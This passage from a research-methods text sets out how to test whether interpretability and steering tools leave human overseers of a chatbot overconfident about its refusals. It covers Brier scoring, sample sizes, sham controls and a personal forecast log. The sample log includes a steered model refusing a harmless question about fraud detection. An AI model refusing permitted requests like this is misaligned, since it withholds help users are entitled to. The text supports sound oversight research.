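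Twenty requests are similar to the ones participants were told to explore and might include other requests for help with fraud. The other 20 are less similar and might include harmless banking questions, fraud requests in another language and scenes for a crime novel. They test whether people know where the chatbot's behaviour changes. Researchers should draw both sets at random from large collections, because requests hand-picked to mislead would make almost anyone look overconfident.

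A test request may be far from what one participant explored but close to what another did. Researchers can check this afterwards by comparing each test request with the closest one the participant tried. Lincroft and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how many tokens must change to turn one prompt into another. The median distance between participants' own prompts and the nearest example was three tokens with PatchLens and one with Transformer Explainer. But this measures only differences in wording. "How do I report a fake invoice?" and "How do I write a fake invoice?" are almost identical, but a good chatbot should answer only the first.

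Researchers should score each forecast against what the chatbot does when they run it. Its replies are partly random, so they should run each request several times and average the scores. People who do not know which group made which forecast can decide which replies count as refusals. They must not use the tool's readings to decide, because the chatbot could answer a request even when its "refusal" feature is strongly active.

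Participants also rate their understanding of the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7 before the session, right after it, and again after the forecasts. Because the second rating comes before the forecasts, they can't affect it.

Finally, they decide whether to release the chatbot or order more tests, with their own payment at stake. Suppose the standard is that it must refuse 95 per cent of fraud requests. Releasing it earns a participant £1 if it meets the standard and costs her £9 if it does not, while ordering more tests costs 50p either way. If *p* is her chance of being right that it meets the standard, releasing it is the better choice when:

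*p* × £1 − (1 − *p*) × £9 > −£0.50

So she should release it only if she is more than 85 per cent sure. Researchers should use several chatbots, some of which meet the standard, so that caution is not always the right answer.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far forecasts are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

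The outcome is 1 if the chatbot refuses and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so lower is better.

Suppose four people forecast whether a chatbot will refuse each of 20 requests, and it refuses 12. C gave ten requests a 90 per cent chance of refusal, and the chatbot refused nine of them. C gave the other ten a 30 per cent chance, and it refused three. D divided the requests in the same way but gave the two groups chances of 100 and 0 per cent.

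| Forecaster | Forecasts | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all 20 | 12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 6.6 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% for all 20 | 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 4.8 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% for ten, 30% for ten | 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 3.0 | 0.15 |
| D | 100% for ten, 0% for ten | 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.0 | 0.20 |

A and B both expect a refusal every time, and both are right 12 times out of 20. B has the better score because her 60 per cent matches how often the chatbot refuses. She is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. C has both calibration and resolution, because his forecasts also separate the requests the chatbot usually refuses from those it usually answers.

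The Brier score combines these two qualities:

Brier score = 0.24 + calibration error − resolution

The 0.24 is the score for always forecasting the overall refusal rate, as B did. Calibration error is the squared gap between a forecast and the refusal rate for the requests that received it, averaged over all requests. For A, this is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Resolution is the squared gap between the refusal rate for those requests and the overall 60 per cent, averaged the same way. For C, the gap is 0.3 in both halves, so his resolution is also 0.09.

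D has the same resolution as C but a calibration error of 0.05. His Brier score is better than B's, but he was certain about all 20 requests and wrong about four. A tool that turned people like B into people like D would therefore improve their Brier scores while making them overconfident. Researchers need a separate measure of overconfidence, which *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* defines as average stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of refusal counts as 70 per cent confidence that the chatbot will answer. On this measure, A is overconfident by 30 percentage points, D by 20, and B and C not at all.

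Paying people according to their Brier scores, where lower is better, encourages honest forecasts. If someone believes there is a 60 per cent chance of refusal, her expected score is 0.24 if she says 60 per cent and 0.33 if she says 90.

### How many people it takes

To compare two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here, *d* is the difference they hope to detect, in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d*.

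The effects in Karny and colleagues' trial were about 0.35. Detecting effects of that size would require about 128 people per group, or 512 in all. This is only a rough guide, because they scored people against the tool's own readings, and the effect on forecasts of a chatbot's replies could be smaller. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 393 people per group.

Small studies can miss important differences. With about 30 people per group, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 2.2 questions out of 13, but not the smaller difference they observed.

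Comparing the tinkerers with each of the other three groups also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by three, which raises the number of people needed per group from 128 to about 171. Researchers can offset some of this increase by having everyone first make a few forecasts about another chatbot, then adjusting for how well they did. If those earlier results correlate at 0.5 with the later ones, the study needs about a quarter fewer people.

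Some conclusions depend on finding no difference, for example between the real tool and the sham. A nonsignificant result doesn't establish this, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Researchers should decide beforehand which differences would be too small to matter, such as three percentage points of overconfidence, and check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that range. This often takes more participants than detecting a moderate effect.

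### What each result would mean

Before collecting data, researchers should name one main comparison. A good choice is overconfidence on the far requests after tinkering versus after prompting alone. The other comparisons would then help explain the result.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Tinkering and the sham both raise confidence above prompting alone, but accuracy stays the same | Using a responsive tool causes overconfidence, even if it reveals nothing |
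| Only the real tool raises confidence, and accuracy stays the same | The real readings persuade people without helping them forecast |
| Tinkerers are more overconfident than people who watch replays | Making the changes oneself adds to overconfidence |
| Tinkerers and replay viewers are equally overconfident, and more so than people who only write prompts | Seeing the changes is enough to cause overconfidence |
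| Tinkering increases overconfidence on far requests but not on near ones | People overestimate how widely their findings apply |
| Tinkering raises confidence and accuracy by the same amount | The added confidence is warranted |
| Tinkerers have less calibration error than the prompting and sham groups, and at least as much resolution | Tinkering improves calibration |
| Tinkerers become less sure of their right and wrong forecasts alike | They are more cautious but no better at telling where they are wrong |
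| Felt understanding rises, but forecasts and release decisions do not change | The feeling has little effect on judgement |
| Forecasts do not change, but tinkerers release more chatbots that fail the standard | People overestimate how thoroughly they have tested the chatbot |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, tinkering might improve calibration on near requests and worsen it on far ones, and an average over all 40 would hide both effects. Results could also differ between chatbots, since people will probably learn more from a tool when the chatbot's features match their labels.

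### Hard questions and suspicious participants

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found this effect among nurses, who were also worse at telling their correct judgements from their incorrect ones on hard cases. A test full of hard requests could therefore make a tool's users look overconfident, regardless of the tool's effect on their confidence.

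Even a sensible person can show this effect. Suppose a forecaster is right about 95 per cent of the easy requests and 55 per cent of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each, but she can't tell which are which. She gives every forecast 75 per cent confidence, which matches her overall accuracy. If researchers later sort the requests by difficulty, she will seem 20 points underconfident on the easy ones and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* attributes the pattern to this kind of difference between what researchers and participants know. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* also found it in a mathematical model of sound reasoning from uncertain evidence.

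Comparing groups on the same requests largely solves the problem, because every group faces the same difficulty. Splitting the requests into near and far is also fairer than sorting them by difficulty, since participants can see that a banking question is unlike the fraud requests they tried. If they are as sure of their forecasts for far requests as for near ones, they have overlooked a difference they could have noticed.

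Researchers can measure how overconfident someone is only from the probabilities, by subtracting the person's accuracy from them. As with PatchLens, they can't do this with ratings of understanding, because those aren't probabilities. They can instead compare the ratings between groups, or check whether people who rate themselves higher also forecast better.

Asking people to rate their confidence can also change how well they perform. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* describes a study in which senior managers did worse on a reasoning test when they had to rate their confidence after each question. It reports that these ratings can help confident people but not less confident people. If tinkering makes people more confident, the ratings could therefore affect the groups differently.

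Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, traced the effect of confidence ratings on performance to the word "confident" and found that rewording the question removed it. Researchers could instead ask, "What is the chance that the chatbot will refuse?" The effect may be small in simpler tasks. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, ratings given after each decision did not affect accuracy. To test whether ratings affect accuracy in their own study, researchers could have some people in every group predict only "refuse" or "answer", and compare their accuracy with that of people who also give ratings.

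Participants may also realise that a tool is a sham. Maaz and colleagues asked people at the end how much control they had felt over the circle and how strongly they believed its movements were random. The answers were similar whether the feedback was real or fake, which suggests that people could not tell the difference. The same two questions would work for a sham interpretability tool. Researchers should ask them after the forecasts, to avoid raising suspicion, and then tell participants about the deception.

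The hardest problem is finding enough overseers. Members of the public are easy to recruit, but their results may not apply to professionals. If 512 professionals are not available, a smaller group could each use both the real tool and the sham, on different chatbots and in random order. This design would require only about 64 overseers to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two results. However, someone who has already used the real tool might recognise the sham, so researchers should also analyse the first session separately.

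### A forecast log for one overseer

An overseer can run a short version of this study on herself. She won't have a sham tool or a control group, but she can find out whether her forecasts deserve the confidence she gives them:

1. Collect requests at random from those the model is likely to receive, and add some unlike the ones she has been exploring.
2. Toss a coin before each request to decide whether to apply the steering.
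3. Write down the chance that the model will refuse.
4. Run the model, record what it does and calculate the squared error.
5. After at least 20 requests, compare the average with the score she would have got by always stating the overall refusal rate.

The coin matters because people who want a result tend to act nearly every time, so they never learn what happens when they don't. Matute and colleagues give the example of a pill that seems to work because 80 per cent of patients who take it recover, even though 80 per cent also recover without it. In experiments, people noticed that an action had no effect when researchers told them to test it and to act on only about half of the occasions.

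The first six entries in a log might look like this:

| Request | Steering | Forecast of refusal | Did it refuse? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fake invoice | On | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Write an email to steal passwords | Off | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Explain how banks detect fraud | On | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Explain how to open a joint account | Off | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Write a con artist's speech for a novel | On | 70% | No | 0.49 |
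| Forge a payslip | Off | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

Her Brier score is 0.29, slightly worse than if she had said 50 per cent every time. The largest error comes from a harmless question that the steered model refused. The model refused two of three requests both with and without steering, so she has no evidence yet that the steering does anything.

Six entries are far too few for firm conclusions, and even 20 can mislead. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time still has about a 13 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 right. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* cites a recommendation of 200 answers at each level of confidence for a reliable calibration curve, which plots confidence against accuracy. To collect that many, an overseer would have to keep her log for many months or combine it with her colleagues', but she can learn where to look much sooner from a few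 large errors.

Writing the forecast first, as Heck advises scientists to do, also makes it harder for her to decide afterwards that she had expected the result.

A good score does not show that she knows why the model refuses. Similarly, in the example from Shiffrin and colleagues, Newton's correct answer about the dice did not show that he could explain it.

The log is also likely to miss rare failures. If the model fails on one request in a thousand, a log of 100 random requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, people tend to underestimate rare events when they rely on their own experience. The overseer should therefore search for serious failures separately, even if her score is high.
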